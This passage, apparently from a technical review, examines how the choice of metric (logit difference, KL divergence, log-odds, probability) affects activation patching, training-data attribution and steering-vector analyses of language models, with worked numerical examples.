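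Another solution is to discard destructive patches. *Test, then Route* (2026) studies how language models follow conditional rules in a prompt when the answer is A or B. It counts a patch as flipping the answer only if A and B together still have at least 30% of the probability. It doesn't apply this rule to its other measure, which is how far the patch moved the logit difference towards its value in the other run. If one run favoured A as strongly as the other favoured B, a patch that erased the preference would score 0.5 on this measure without flipping the answer.

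A patch can also move the logit difference most of the way without changing which answer ranks higher, or reverse the ranking with a small shift if the two logits were already close. Heimersheim and Nanda advise against yes-or-no metrics when searching for components, because many components each make a small contribution, but they consider such metrics reasonable for confirming that a finished circuit gets the answer right.

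### KL divergence has no slope at the clean run

Damage and suppression both complicate the logit difference, which is a reason to use a metric that compares the whole output, such as KL divergence. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) recommends KL divergence for ACDC, an algorithm that patches the connections between components and removes those that barely change the metric. Otherwise, ACDC can end up with a circuit that does the task better than the full model.

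Leaving the negative heads 10.7 and 11.10 out of the circuit increases Mary's lead over John, so the circuit scores more than 100% on the logit difference even though it no longer behaves like the model. KL divergence penalises a change in either direction, but, as Heimersheim and Nanda point out, it also responds to changes that have nothing to do with the task.

KL divergence causes a different problem for attribution patching, a fast approximation that Nanda introduced. Ordinary patching needs a separate run for every component, but attribution patching estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass, which calculates gradients. For GPT-2 XL and a 100-token prompt, Nanda estimates that this is about 30,000 times faster than patching every head at every position.

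The method assumes that the metric $L$ changes in a straight line. For an activation $a$, the estimated effect of replacing its clean value with its corrupted one is

$$\Delta L \approx (a_{\text{corr}} - a_{\text{clean}})\cdot\frac{\partial L}{\partial a}\bigg|_{a_{\text{clean}}}$$

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, explain why this fails for KL divergence. The divergence from the clean run is zero at the clean run and can't be negative, so the clean run is its lowest point, where the slope is zero. The formula for the gradient gives the same result:

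$$\frac{\partial}{\partial z_i} D(P_{\text{cl}} \parallel P) = P(i) - P_{\text{cl}}(i)$$

On the clean run, the two probabilities are equal for every token, so the gradient is zero with respect to every logit and every activation that feeds into the logits. Every component therefore gets an estimated effect of exactly zero.

In the three-token example, the clean logits are 2 for Rome, 1 for Paris and 0 for London. If a corrupted activation lowers Rome's logit by 1, the KL divergence rises from 0 to 0.120, but attribution patching predicts no change. It correctly predicts that the logit difference between Rome and Paris falls by 1.

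This problem arises only when the gradient comes from the clean run. Nanda's original version takes the gradient from the corrupted run, where the distribution differs from the clean one, so the gradient usually isn't zero. Syed and colleagues took the gradient from the clean run but avoided the problem by using task-specific metrics such as the logit difference.

Another remedy is to average the gradient over several points between the clean and corrupted activations, as integrated gradients does for images. *SAGE* (2024), which tests methods for splitting activations into interpretable features, describes this approach but uses a version that takes less computation because it includes only the clean and corrupted activations. In the example, the gradient with respect to the size of the change is 0 at the clean activation and 0.243 at the corrupted one. Their average, 0.121, is close to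 the true effect of 0.120. The approximation would be worse for a larger change, or for an activation that affects the logits less regularly.

A log-probability close to zero causes a milder version of the same problem. If Rome has a probability of 99% in the clean run and a patch lowers its logit by 10, the log-probability falls by 5.4. The slope at the clean run is only 0.01, so attribution patching predicts a fall of 0.1. This kind of error makes an important component look irrelevant. Nanda considers it much worse than a false alarm, because researchers can check false alarms with ordinary patching.

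Even when the metric is linear in the logits, attribution patching can be inaccurate in parts of the network, because the layers between the component and the output are nonlinear. On the docstring task, Syed and colleagues found only a weak relationship between the estimated and actual effects of patching a connection ($R^2 = 0.27$). The slope of the best-fitting line suggested that attribution patching overestimated the effects about twofold.

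Even so, ranking connections by these estimates recovered the known circuit better than ACDC did on two of three tasks, while ACDC with KL divergence did better on the third. Earlier researchers identified the "known" circuits, and Syed and colleagues caution that these are imperfect, so a small difference between two methods' results doesn't establish which is more accurate.

### Findings that survive a change of metric

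Like Meng and colleagues, Zhang and Nanda found a clear peak in the middle layers of GPT-2 XL, around layer 16, when they corrupted the prompt with noise and patched five layers together at the last subject token. The peak was no longer prominent when they replaced tokens instead, whether they measured probability or logit difference. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times higher with noise than with token replacement.

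Patching several layers together also inflated the peak. In the setting Meng and colleagues used, with noise as the corruption and probability as the metric, the peak was 40% to 75% higher than the sum of the effects of patching the same layers one at a time. The evidence for the middle layers therefore depends mainly on the type of corruption and how many layers are patched together, and much less on the metric.

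Noise may exaggerate effects because it disrupts the model. In the Mary-and-John task, the name-mover heads in GPT-2 small normally give 58% of their attention to the correct name. With noise on the second "John", they give 26% and 21% to the two names. Noise also made head 0.10, which Wang and colleagues had found helpful, appear harmful. This effect was large enough to count as a detection on probability and KL divergence but not on logit difference, so using logit difference reduced the error, although the noise still disrupted the model.

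The main helpful heads varied less with the metric. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the second "John", they found the same five helpful heads with all three metrics. On the docstring task, two heads in the last layer were detected under every combination of metric and corruption, usually with the largest effects.

*Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives further support, using a method that ranks components without patching. The researchers took gradients of a task loss over several paraphrases of each prompt and looked for directions the gradients shared. On the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small, the ten heads ranked highest all belonged to the known circuit. The method ranks components without a corrupted prompt, although the researchers used corrupted activations to evaluate the rankings.

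Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, found similar stability in a different kind of experiment. They copied weights or activations from a model trained to follow instructions into its base model. To find the components that turn an instruction into output, they measured both the KL divergence of the next-token distribution and how far an internal vector pointed in a direction associated with following instructions. The two measures gave similar patterns. This is encouraging for KL divergence, but they didn't compare it with probability or logit difference.

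### Which metrics do studies of newer models use?

The largest model Zhang and Nanda tested was GPT-J, released in 2021. No one seems to have repeated their full comparison of metrics on a current large model, although several recent studies have chosen metrics in response to the same problems.

*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), which studies how models distinguish living things from objects, comes closest to a direct comparison. The paper tried three metrics on several models. The first was the average logit of words for living things minus the average logit of words for objects. The second was the same difference for only the highest-scoring words, and the third was the difference in average probabilities. The paper chose the first because it was stable across models, while the probability differences fell within a very narrow range. For example, if a typical word has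 a probability of 0.0002 in one group and 0.0001 in the other, the difference is only 0.0001, even though one word is twice as likely as the other.

*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) uses two metrics to study why models miscount the letters in words. One is the correct token's logit minus the average logit of the two most likely wrong tokens. The other is the difference in probability between the correct answer and the model's actual prediction. The logit metric is better for tracing contributions through the network, while the probability metric shows how much probability the model has moved to the wrong answer.

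*Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) uses multiple-choice questions and compares the change in the correct option's logit with the change in the average logit of all four options, because some components help by lowering the wrong options. Since the average covers only four options, suppressing one of them has a noticeable effect on the metric. If a component lowers one wrong option's logit by 4, the average falls by 1, so the correct option gains 1 relative to the average.

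*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) patches all 36 layers of Qwen3-4B on 160 pairs of prompts about choosing between short-term and long-term options. It records both the logit difference and the log-probability of each answer, as Heimersheim and Nanda recommend. If both log-probabilities fall, the patch has moved probability to unrelated tokens. If one rises and the other falls, the patch may have supported the first answer or only suppressed the second.

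Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) show in *Slaying the Hydra* that agreeing on a metric doesn't settle which components matter. They used the logit difference throughout, on GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B. GPT-2 small has backup heads that take over when a researcher disables the name movers. When the team replaced each group's clean activations with corrupted ones, the backups appeared far more important, with an effect of 0.74 against 0.14 for the name movers. The team then repeated the test while holding various later components at their clean values so that they couldn't compensate. The name movers' average effect rose to 1.16, against 0.60 for the backups.

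They also found that the way researchers summarise a circuit's score can reverse the result. A common test patches every component outside the circuit and measures how much of the logit difference remains. Repeating this for circuits of increasing size gives a curve that reaches 1 when the circuit matches the full model. For subject–verb agreement in Qwen3-1.7B, one method recovered much of the behaviour with very small circuits. Another recovered nothing until its circuits included about 1% of the components, and then exceeded the full model's logit difference.

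The second method had the larger area under the curve, 1.01 to 0.94, partly because overshooting increases the area. Vaidyanathan and colleagues proposed a score that gives small circuits more weight and no credit for overshooting. The first method did better on that score, 0.76 to 0.59.

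## Does tracing an answer to its source texts depend on the loss?

Training data attribution methods look for the training texts that led a model to give an answer. Most compare gradients, usually of the training loss. For a language model, that loss is cross-entropy, the negative log-probability of each token. When a model has memorised its training texts, cross-entropy gradients can miss the documents it learned the answer from, but log-odds gradients often recover them.

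### Scoring a document by its gradient

The direct way to measure a document's influence is to remove it, retrain the model and see how the answer changes. Doing this for every document would cost far too much, so influence functions estimate the result from the trained model. The score of a document $d$ for a query $q$ is

$$\tau(d,q) = \nabla_\theta L(q)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(d)$$

The document's gradient, $\nabla_\theta L(d)$, shows how training on the document would move the model's parameters $\theta$. The query's gradient shows which movements would make the answer more likely. If the two gradients align, training on the document makes the answer more likely. The Hessian matrix $H$ describes the curvature of the training loss, and its inverse gives more weight to movements that barely raise the loss on the other training texts. A large model's Hessian is too big to compute,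 so a method called EK-FAC approximates it layer by layer. Grad-Dot omits the Hessian and takes the dot product of the two gradients.

The formula has two readouts, one for the query and one for the document. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) notes that the derivation allows any readout for the query, although some work better in practice. It uses log-odds for classifiers and the training loss for GPT-2. When the answer is a single token, switching the query's readout between log-odds and loss multiplies every document's score by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same. Switching the document's readout can change the ranking, because the factor varies from token to token.

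### Cross-entropy gives learned tokens little weight

With respect to a token's probability $p$, the derivatives of cross-entropy and of the negative log-odds are

$$\frac{d}{dp}\big(-\log p\big) = -\frac{1}{p}, \qquad \frac{d}{dp}\left(-\log\frac{p}{1-p}\right) = -\frac{1}{p(1-p)}$$

The first is $1-p$ times the second. By the chain rule, the same holds for the gradients with respect to the model's parameters:

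$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{cross-entropy}} = (1-p)\,\nabla_\theta L_{\text{log-odds}}$$

A token predicted with $p = 0.99$ therefore keeps one hundredth of its log-odds weight, while a token with $p = 0.2$ keeps four fifths. Suppose a document gives Marie Curie's birthplace as Warsaw. If the model has learned this fact, it may give "Warsaw" a probability of 0.99 and some unpredictable word later in the sentence a probability of 0.2. Compared with log-odds, cross-entropy increases the unpredictable word's weight relative to "Warsaw" by a factor of 80.

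The gradient saturates here, as it does in attribution patching. The gradient from "Warsaw" is tiny, so one more training step on it would hardly change the model, even though removing every document that mentions Warsaw could change the answer completely. Some methods rescale each document's gradient to length one, but this doesn't increase the weight of "Warsaw" relative to the other words in the same document.

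Log-odds also has a drawback. Its gradient with respect to the logits has a length between 1 and about 1.41 for every token, however confident the model is, so words that are easy to guess from grammar alone get about as much weight as the words that state the fact.

### A test with invented facts

Yu, Wang and colleagues compared the two losses in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts, so the model could have learned them only from the fine-tuning documents. In one task, each invented function always returns the same invented value. In the other, a rule sorts objects into two queues, for example by whether a suitcase has a red strap.

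Each fact appeared in up to 50 differently worded documents, and the test questions used wording that none of these documents contained. For a fact with 50 documents, the score was recall, the fraction of those documents that a method ranked in its top 50. A harder version of the function task added one distractor per document, a single line that copied the question's wording but described an unrelated function.

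In one example, cross-entropy ranked a document that stated the fact 582nd out of 1,000, and log-odds ranked it first. In another, from the queue task, switching from cross-entropy to log-odds moved the document from 1,499th to 12th out of 1,500. Cross-entropy gave its highest scores to the names of items, while log-odds gave its highest scores to the words that named the queue.

The researchers also changed how they combined the token scores, averaging only the ten highest in each document instead of all of them. The next table shows Grad-Dot's recall for one model trained with distractors, with 50 facts and 50 documents per fact:

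| Loss for the documents | All tokens | Top ten tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| Log-odds | 0.35 | 1.00 |

Both changes were necessary here, but the averages over different numbers of documents per fact show that this depends on the task:

| Task | Cross-entropy, all tokens | Cross-entropy, top ten | Log-odds, all tokens | Log-odds, top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
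| Functions with distractors | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.99 |
| Queues | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.31 |

Changing the loss nearly solved the function task when there were no distractors. Adding distractors created a separate problem with document length. They had about 12 tokens and the real documents about 250, so averaging over all tokens diluted the real documents' scores much more. Summing the scores instead raised Grad-Dot's recall to 0.85 with log-odds, but only to 0.06 with cross-entropy.

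Across six methods, the two changes together raised average recall by 35 to 72 percentage points. The loss was only partly responsible for these gains. For Grad-Dot, the averages in the table imply a gain of 73 points from both changes, 38 from the loss alone and 7 from token selection alone. But for EK-FAC with distractors, token selection alone raised recall from 0.06 to 0.87.

BM25, a keyword search that doesn't use the model, averaged at least 0.96 on all three tasks because the invented names and unusual properties made the right documents easy to find. The benchmark is therefore better for comparing losses than for showing that gradients are the best way to find the source of a fact.

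### TRAK used log-odds, then put the factor back

Log-odds had already appeared in TRAK, a widely used attribution method, but for a different reason. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, wanted to use a known formula for how removing one training example changes a logistic regression, a simple model with two outcomes. If $f$ is the log-odds of the correct output, cross-entropy becomes

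$$-\log p = \log\left(1+e^{-f}\right)$$

which is the loss of a logistic regression. They treated $f$ as a linear function of the parameters, compressed the gradients with a random projection, and applied the formula. It includes a factor of $1-p$ for each training example, which turns the log-odds gradient back into the cross-entropy gradient.

For an example with one label, this restores the cross-entropy weighting exactly. For a document with many tokens, Yu and colleagues followed TRAK and scaled the whole document by a single factor, one minus its tokens' average probability. This failed badly with distractors because the model had memorised the real documents so well that their factor was below 0.01, compared with 0.17 to 0.20 for the distractors. Distractors got about 20 times as much weight, and a distractor ranked first for every query. Dropping the factor raised TRAK's average recall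 from 0.00 to 0.24.

*Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that compressing gradients into too few dimensions can also prevent TRAK from reliably identifying influential examples. The results on the function task without distractors fit this: dropping the factor changed TRAK's recall only from 0.36 to 0.37, but increasing the number of dimensions from 4,000 to about 127,000 raised it to 0.76.

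### Removing the texts and retraining

A method can find the documents that state a fact without finding those that changed the model. To test whether methods find the documents that changed the model, Yu and colleagues used FTRACE-TREX, a benchmark that links facts to sentences from Wikipedia. They fine-tuned mT5-small, a 300-million-parameter model, and chose 50 facts it had learned. For each method, they removed the 11,522 highest-ranked of about 1.56 million training examples and retrained the model. A larger fall in accuracy on the 50 facts means the method had found more influential examples.

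| Examples removed | Fall with the published score | Fall with log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked highest by TRAK | 8 points | 40 points |
| Ranked highest by EK-FAC | 30 points | 44 points |
| Ranked highest by Grad-Dot | 7 points | 22 points |
| Ranked highest by BM25 | 15 points | – |
| All those labelled as stating the facts | 9 points | – |

This is cleaner evidence about the loss because these scores used every token. Selecting the top ten made little further difference. TRAK's fall was 4.9 times as large with log-odds, but it was weak to begin with. The researchers ran TRAK on one trained model, while Park and colleagues had combined ten models and reported a fall of 34% in a similar test. EK-FAC was already the strongest method and still improved by about 15 points.

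Removing every example labelled as stating the facts had surprisingly little effect. Removing the examples ranked highest by log-odds also lowered accuracy on other facts of the same kind, by 8 to 15 points. From some of these examples, the model apparently learned what sort of answer to give, such as a city for a birthplace, as well as the particular fact.

By contrast, loss gradients worked best for pretraining, where a model first learns from a huge body of text, when Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) compared several readouts on models with up to 8 billion parameters in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*. TRAK almost completely failed when searching 19.6 million sentences. They attribute this largely to its use of log-odds gradients with the $1-p$ factor applied once per example instead of once per token, and to the lack of rescaling to length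 one. Applying the factor to each token would give back the cross-entropy gradients.

The two studies may disagree because their models had memorised the texts to different degrees. In the study by Chang and colleagues, TRAK's factor ranged from 0.6 to 1.0, so the average token probability in a sentence was at most 0.4. In the memorised documents of the function task with distractors, that average was above 0.99. When probabilities are less saturated, log-odds have less to correct but still give extra weight to easily guessed words. Even so, Chang and colleagues suspect that saturation occurs for the most common facts, for which their method found fewer supporting texts. Neither study combined log-odds with token selection on pretraining data.

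### Tracing an answer to passages in the prompt

The evidence for an answer can also be in the prompt, for instance when a model answers from a set of news articles. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, trace a response to such passages without using gradients:

1. Remove a random selection of sentences from the articles.
2. Compute the probability that the model would still write its original response.
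3. Convert this probability to log-odds, and repeat with other random selections.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the log-odds from which sentences were present, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. Each sentence's weight is its score.

In their example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 repetitions were enough for a prompt with 98 sentences.

They fit log-odds because probabilities must stay between 0 and 1, which makes them hard to predict with a sum. Suppose a response has log-odds of −1 without either of two sentences, and each sentence adds 3. The probability rises from 27% to 88% with one sentence and to 99% with both. A linear model of probability that added the first gain twice would predict 149% for both. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) uses log-odds for the same reason.

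For long responses, log-odds and log-probability are almost the same. If each of a response's 50 tokens has a probability of 0.9, the whole response has a probability of about 0.5%, a log-probability of −5.27 and log-odds of −5.26. The choice between them matters mainly for short answers that the model is nearly certain to give.

### Log-odds does not remove credit for suppression

For any one token, the gradients of cross-entropy and log-odds point in the same direction and differ only in length. Switching to log-odds therefore fixes saturation, but the score still includes the effect of suppressing competing tokens.

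In the example where Rome has a probability of 0.665 and Paris 0.245, imagine that training on document A would raise Rome's logit by 0.1, while training on document B would lower Paris's logit by 0.2:

| Readout for the query | Document A | Document B |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of Rome | +0.034 | +0.049 |
| Log-odds of Rome | +0.100 | +0.146 |
| Raw logit of Rome | +0.1 | 0 |

Document B scores about 1.46 times as high as A on both of the first two readouts, although it doesn't support Rome directly.

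Training texts do compete like this. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, trained GPT-2-style models with and without the sentences that supported particular facts. Removing some of these sentences corrected answers to other questions. For example, removing the texts about Warsaw stopped "Warsaw" from competing with "Prague" as the model's answer for the capital of the Czech Republic, so the model could answer correctly.

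If the competitor is known, a researcher can include it in the score. Sindlinger and colleagues subtracted a training sentence's influence on an incorrect test sentence from its influence on the correct one. The subtraction was essential for finding relevant training sentences for reflexive pronouns ("himself" or "herself") and for words such as "anymore" that need a negative. It made little difference for facts and for two other grammatical patterns.

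*Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) also compares right and wrong sentences, using the difference $m$ between their log-probabilities. It applies a logistic loss to this difference, which multiplies the gradient by $1/(1+e^m)$. This weighting is meant to focus on weak preferences, but it brings back saturation, so a pair with $m = 4.6$ gets a weight of only 0.01.

Scoring each document's influence on the target's centred logit and on the competitor's separately could show whether the document supports the target or suppresses the competitor. Yu and colleagues varied only the documents' loss and used log-odds for every query, so their results don't show how many of the top documents worked by suppressing a competitor.

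## Does a steering vector act on logits, odds or probabilities?

A steering vector added just before the output shifts each logit in proportion to the vector's strength. The odds between two tokens therefore change exponentially with strength, so a token's probability can stay near zero over several increases in strength and then rise sharply. This pattern holds only roughly when the vector is added at earlier layers.

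### Equal steps can look like a threshold

Suppose we add a vector $v$ with strength $m$ to the model's final representation $h$, after the last normalisation. The logit of token $i$ becomes

$$z_i(m) = (h + mv)\cdot u_i = z_i + m s_i, \qquad s_i = v \cdot u_i$$

where $u_i$ is the token's unembedding vector. The score $s_i$ is the same for every prompt. The ratio of two tokens' probabilities is the exponential of their logit difference, so

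$$\frac{p_i(m)}{p_j(m)} = \frac{p_i}{p_j}\, e^{m(s_i - s_j)}$$

If a strength of 1 triples the odds of Rome against Paris, a strength of 2 multiplies them by 9 and a strength of 4 by 81.

Now take a target whose log-odds are $m - 6$:

| Strength | Log-odds | Probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0.0025 | −6.00 |
| 2 | −4 | 0.018 | −4.02 |
| 4 | −2 | 0.12 | −2.13 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.50 | −0.69 |
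| 8 | 2 | 0.88 | −0.13 |
| 10 | 4 | 0.98 | −0.02 |

Each step adds 2 to the log-odds, but the first step raises the probability by 1.6 percentage points and the third raises it by 38. A researcher who measured probability and stopped at a strength of 2 might conclude that the vector does almost nothing, although it has already moved the log-odds a third of the way to even odds. The log-probability rises with the log-odds at first and then levels off.

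The log-odds follow a straight line here only if the vector shifts all the competitors' logits equally, or if there is just one competitor.

### Steering and examples add up in log-odds

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, found this S-shaped curve when they steered models towards personas. They used five sets of 1,000 questions, covering traits such as psychopathy, narcissism and moral nihilism. The model answered "Yes" or "No" to whether it would make a given statement, and "Yes" matched the trait for half of the questions. They varied the steering strength and included between 0 and 128 trait-matching example answers in the prompt.

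Their argument for a straight line in log-odds has three steps:

1. Assume that an activation is a weighted sum of concept directions that are nearly perpendicular to each other.
2. Assume that a logistic classifier can read a concept from the activation. The concept's log-odds are then a constant plus the activation's dot product with the concept's direction $d$.
3. Adding $m d$ to the activation raises that dot product by $m\lVert d \rVert^2$, whatever the prompt was.

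They interpret this in Bayesian terms. Examples in the prompt are evidence for a persona, and steering changes the model's prior belief in it. Each further example adds less evidence than the one before, which gives

$$\text{log-odds} = a m + b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

for $N$ examples, with four constants to fit. With $a = \gamma = 1$, $b = -6$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, the log-odds are $m - 6 + \sqrt{N}$. The model then needs 36 examples to reach even odds without steering, 16 at a strength of 2 and only 4 at a strength of 4.

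For Llama-3.1-8B, the formula's predictions at steering strengths not used in the fitting correlated at 0.98 with the measured probabilities, averaged over the five personas. The formula also predicted how many examples would tip the model towards the persona, with a correlation of 0.97. The fit was about as good for Llama-3.1-70B and two other models. It was weaker, at 0.87, for traits that Llama-3.1-8B already tended to show.

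This is good evidence for an S-shaped curve, but a less demanding test of whether the log-odds are linear. If the formula predicts 0.01 where the model gives 0.0001, the correlation between probabilities barely drops, but the log-odds are off by 4.6. Bigelow and colleagues also fitted averages over 100 prompts, so the formula might describe individual prompts less well.

The relationship was linear only for steering strengths between about −3 and 3 for the three darkest traits, and between −1.5 and 1.5 for the two nihilistic ones. At larger strengths in either direction, the probability of a trait-matching answer drifted towards 0.5, even with many examples in the prompt. Steering usually worked at only one layer or a few, and it had no clear effect on Phi-4-mini.

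### Why a token's probability can rise and then fall

If there are only two possible answers, a steering vector that makes one more likely must make the other less likely. When the model chooses from a whole vocabulary, the vector can raise a token's logit and still lower its probability, because it raises another token's logit more.

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, worked this out for a simplified language model. Its vocabulary splits into separate concepts, each prompt contains tokens from one concept only, and the model has learned the training probabilities perfectly. The steering vector is the average representation of prompts with the target concept minus the average for prompts without it. Steering then reweights each token:

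$$p_z(m) = \frac{p_z\, e^{mM(z)}}{\sum_{k} p_k\, e^{mM(k)}}$$

The score $M(z)$ is the token's average log-probability after prompts with the concept, minus its average after prompts without it. The paper calls this score "log-odds", but it compares the same token across two sets of prompts rather than comparing that token with other tokens.

The rate at which a token's probability changes shows the softmax coupling:

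$$\frac{dp_z}{dm} = p_z(m)\,\big(M(z) - \bar{M}(m)\big)$$

Here $\bar{M}(m)$ is the average score of all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. A token gains probability only while its score is above this average. Steering moves probability to high-scoring tokens, which raises the average until it exceeds most tokens' scores.

Imagine steering towards joy with three tokens. "Fine" has a logit of 4 and a score of 0, "happy" has a logit of 2 and a score of 1, and "ecstatic" has a logit of −2 and a score of 2:

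| Strength | "fine" | "happy" | "ecstatic" | "happy" and "ecstatic" together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 12% | 0.2% | 12% |
| 2 | 47% | 47% | 6% | 53% |
| 3 | 21% | 58% | 21% | 79% |
| 4 | 6% | 47% | 47% | 94% |
| 6 | 0.2% | 12% | 88% | 99.8% |

The probability of "happy" ended exactly where it started, although the vector raised its logit by 6. Its logit difference from "fine" grew by 1 with every unit of steering strength, while its log-odds rose and then fell.

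The combined probability of the two joyful tokens follows an S-shaped curve, but its log-odds do not follow a straight line. They rise by about 1.05 per unit of steering strength between 0 and 2, and by 1.72 between 4 and 6, as "ecstatic" comes to make up most of that probability. The straight line that Bigelow and colleagues fitted is therefore a special case, which holds exactly if all the tokens for a concept share one score and all other tokens share another.

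The theory predicts that most tokens' probabilities rise to a peak and then fall, with unrelated tokens peaking before the target concept's tokens. Only the highest-scoring tokens' probabilities should keep rising. The target concept's total probability should follow an S-shaped curve.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested these predictions on eleven models, from a one-layer network with 9 million parameters to Qwen3-8B, using 12 concepts such as joy, evil and medicine. The rise and fall appeared across models and concepts. At high strengths, the most likely tokens usually suited the concept, such as "ecstatic" and "laughter" for joy. At the last layer, these dominant tokens tended to have extreme scores, as the theory predicts. At middle layers they generally didn't, and at early layers they were less often related to the concept.

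The evidence for an S-shaped curve was weaker for whole concepts. The researchers sampled 32 completions for each of 12 prompts and used another model to judge whether the concept was present. They report that the prediction held more often than not. Some curves dipped before rising again, partly because of errors by the judge model. When they steered Gemma 3 1B towards evil, for example, the judge model classified words such as "cold" and "sad" as evil, which produced a false early rise. A stricter judge prompt removed much of that rise.

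Real transformers also depart from the formula at very large steering strengths. Normalisation rescales the representation before the unembedding, so the logits can't keep growing. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the logits approach fixed values that depend on the steering vector but not on the prompt. This may explain the drift towards 0.5 in the persona experiments, since a model that always gave the same answer would match the trait half of the time.

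### What steering costs

Steering usually changes more than the intended behaviour, and KL divergence from the unsteered model is one way to measure the total change. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) derives an approximation for small interventions:

$$D(P_0 \parallel P_m) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{Var}_{P_0}(\Delta z)$$

For small logit shifts, the KL divergence KL(original ‖ steered) between the output distributions is approximately half the variance of the shifts, with each token weighted by its original probability. If a steering vector adds the same amount to every logit, the variance and the KL divergence are both zero. Lowering only Rome's logit by 1, when Rome has a probability of 0.665, gives a variance of 0.223 and an estimated KL divergence of 0.111, close to the true value of 0.120.

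At the last layer, doubling the strength doubles the logit shifts and therefore quadruples the estimated damage. Taimeskhanov and colleagues derive the same quadratic relationship for the rise in training loss in their simplified model. They then tested real models on a million tokens of web text and found that the loss rose as the strength moved away from zero in either direction, then levelled off at large strengths.

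### Straight lines and mixtures

If the change in probabilities is what matters, distance between representations should reflect it. Park and colleagues develop this idea in their paper on the geometry of softmax. They describe the same prediction in two ways. One is the representation $\lambda$ itself. The other is the average unembedding vector, weighted by the probabilities that $\lambda$ produces:

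$$\phi(\lambda) = \sum_y p_y\, u_y$$

They call the first description primal and the second dual. A straight line between two predictions means something different in each.

Suppose one prompt gives "Paris" 90%, "the" 9.9% and "Berlin" 0.1%, while another prompt swaps the values for "Paris" and "Berlin". Halfway along the straight line between the two representations, each logit is the average of its two end values. Each probability is then proportional to the geometric mean of its end values:

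| | "Paris" | "Berlin" | "the" |
|---|---|---|---|
| First prompt | 90% | 0.1% | 9.9% |
| Second prompt | 0.1% | 90% | 9.9% |
| Halfway between the representations | 19% | 19% | 62% |
| Halfway between the average vectors | 45% | 45% | 9.9% |

The primal midpoint gives more probability to tokens that are plausible after both prompts, so "the" is the most likely token. The dual midpoint is a mixture of the two distributions, and the mixture is exact if the representation has enough dimensions to express any distribution over the tokens, as in this example. Park and colleagues compare the primal midpoint to AND and the dual midpoint to OR.

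Real models showed the same behaviour. In an image model, the midpoint of the primal path between a prompt about a black dog and one about a white dog gave a picture of a black-and-white dog a much higher probability than either prompt did.

### Adding a probe to a representation is a type mismatch

Many steering methods start from a linear probe, a vector $\beta$ used to predict a concept from the representation $\lambda$. The concept's log-odds are $\beta\cdot\lambda + b$. Ordinary steering, which Park and colleagues call Euclidean steering, adds $\beta$ to $\lambda$.

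One objection to adding a probe to a representation is that they are different types of object. Suppose one list gives the amount of each food in a shopping basket and another gives the prices. Multiplying them item by item and adding up the results gives the bill, but adding the price list to the basket makes no sense, because the result would depend on whether we weighed the food in grams or kilograms. Similarly, we can rescale a model's internal coordinates and adjust its later weights so that every prediction stays the same, but adding the probe to the representation would then steer the model differently.

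Their alternative, dual steering, adds the probe to the average unembedding vector:

$$\phi(\lambda_t) = \phi(\lambda_0) + t\beta$$

Here is how the two methods differ for the prompt "He is my" when we steer from male to female words. Suppose the model gives "father" 60%, "mother" 5% and "friend" 35%, and that the probe's score for "friend" is halfway between its scores for the other two:

| Share of "mother" among the two parents | Ordinary steering: father, mother, friend | Dual steering: father, mother, friend |
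|---|---|---|
| 8% (start) | 60%, 5%, 35% | 60%, 5%, 35% |
| 50% | 25%, 25%, 50% | 32.5%, 32.5%, 35% |
| 92% | 5%, 60%, 35% | 5%, 60%, 35% |

Ordinary steering raises the probability of "friend" to 50% midway, even though the word is gender-neutral. The cause is the same geometric averaging that made "the" more likely between Paris and Berlin. With more steering, "mother" becomes more likely and "friend" falls towards zero. Dual steering keeps "friend" at 35% throughout.

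### How dual steering works

The average vector $\phi$ can't take just any value, because an average of token vectors must lie somewhere among them. So Park and colleagues don't jump to a new $\phi$. They take many small steps in $\lambda$, each of which solves

$$\text{Cov}(u)\,\Delta\lambda = \varepsilon\beta$$

$\text{Cov}(u)$ is the covariance of the unembedding vectors under the current probabilities. It measures how strongly the prediction responds to a step in each direction. Solving the equation divides by that response, so the step is longer in directions that barely change the prediction and shorter in sensitive ones. The covariance changes with the probabilities, so the method recomputes it at every step.

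The equation may have no solution when the model is confident. If only "father" and "uncle" have any probability, the covariance contains no variation in gender. The researchers add a small constant to the covariance's diagonal, which makes the early steps spread probability over more tokens until the female words also get some. They also save time by computing the covariance from the 20,000 most likely tokens instead of all 262,000.

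Their theorem gives a reason to expect the dual path to preserve everything else. If a representation minimizes the KL divergence $D(P_0 \parallel P)$ from the original distribution among all representations with a given probe value, it lies on that path.

A second part of the theorem concerns off-target changes. It assumes that words come in pairs such as "father" and "mother", and that the distribution is "concept-factorizable", meaning that the odds between female and male are the same in every pair. The divergence then splits into two parts:

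$$D(P_0 \parallel P) = (\text{original probability of all pairs}) \times D_{\text{concept}} + D_{\text{off-target}}$$

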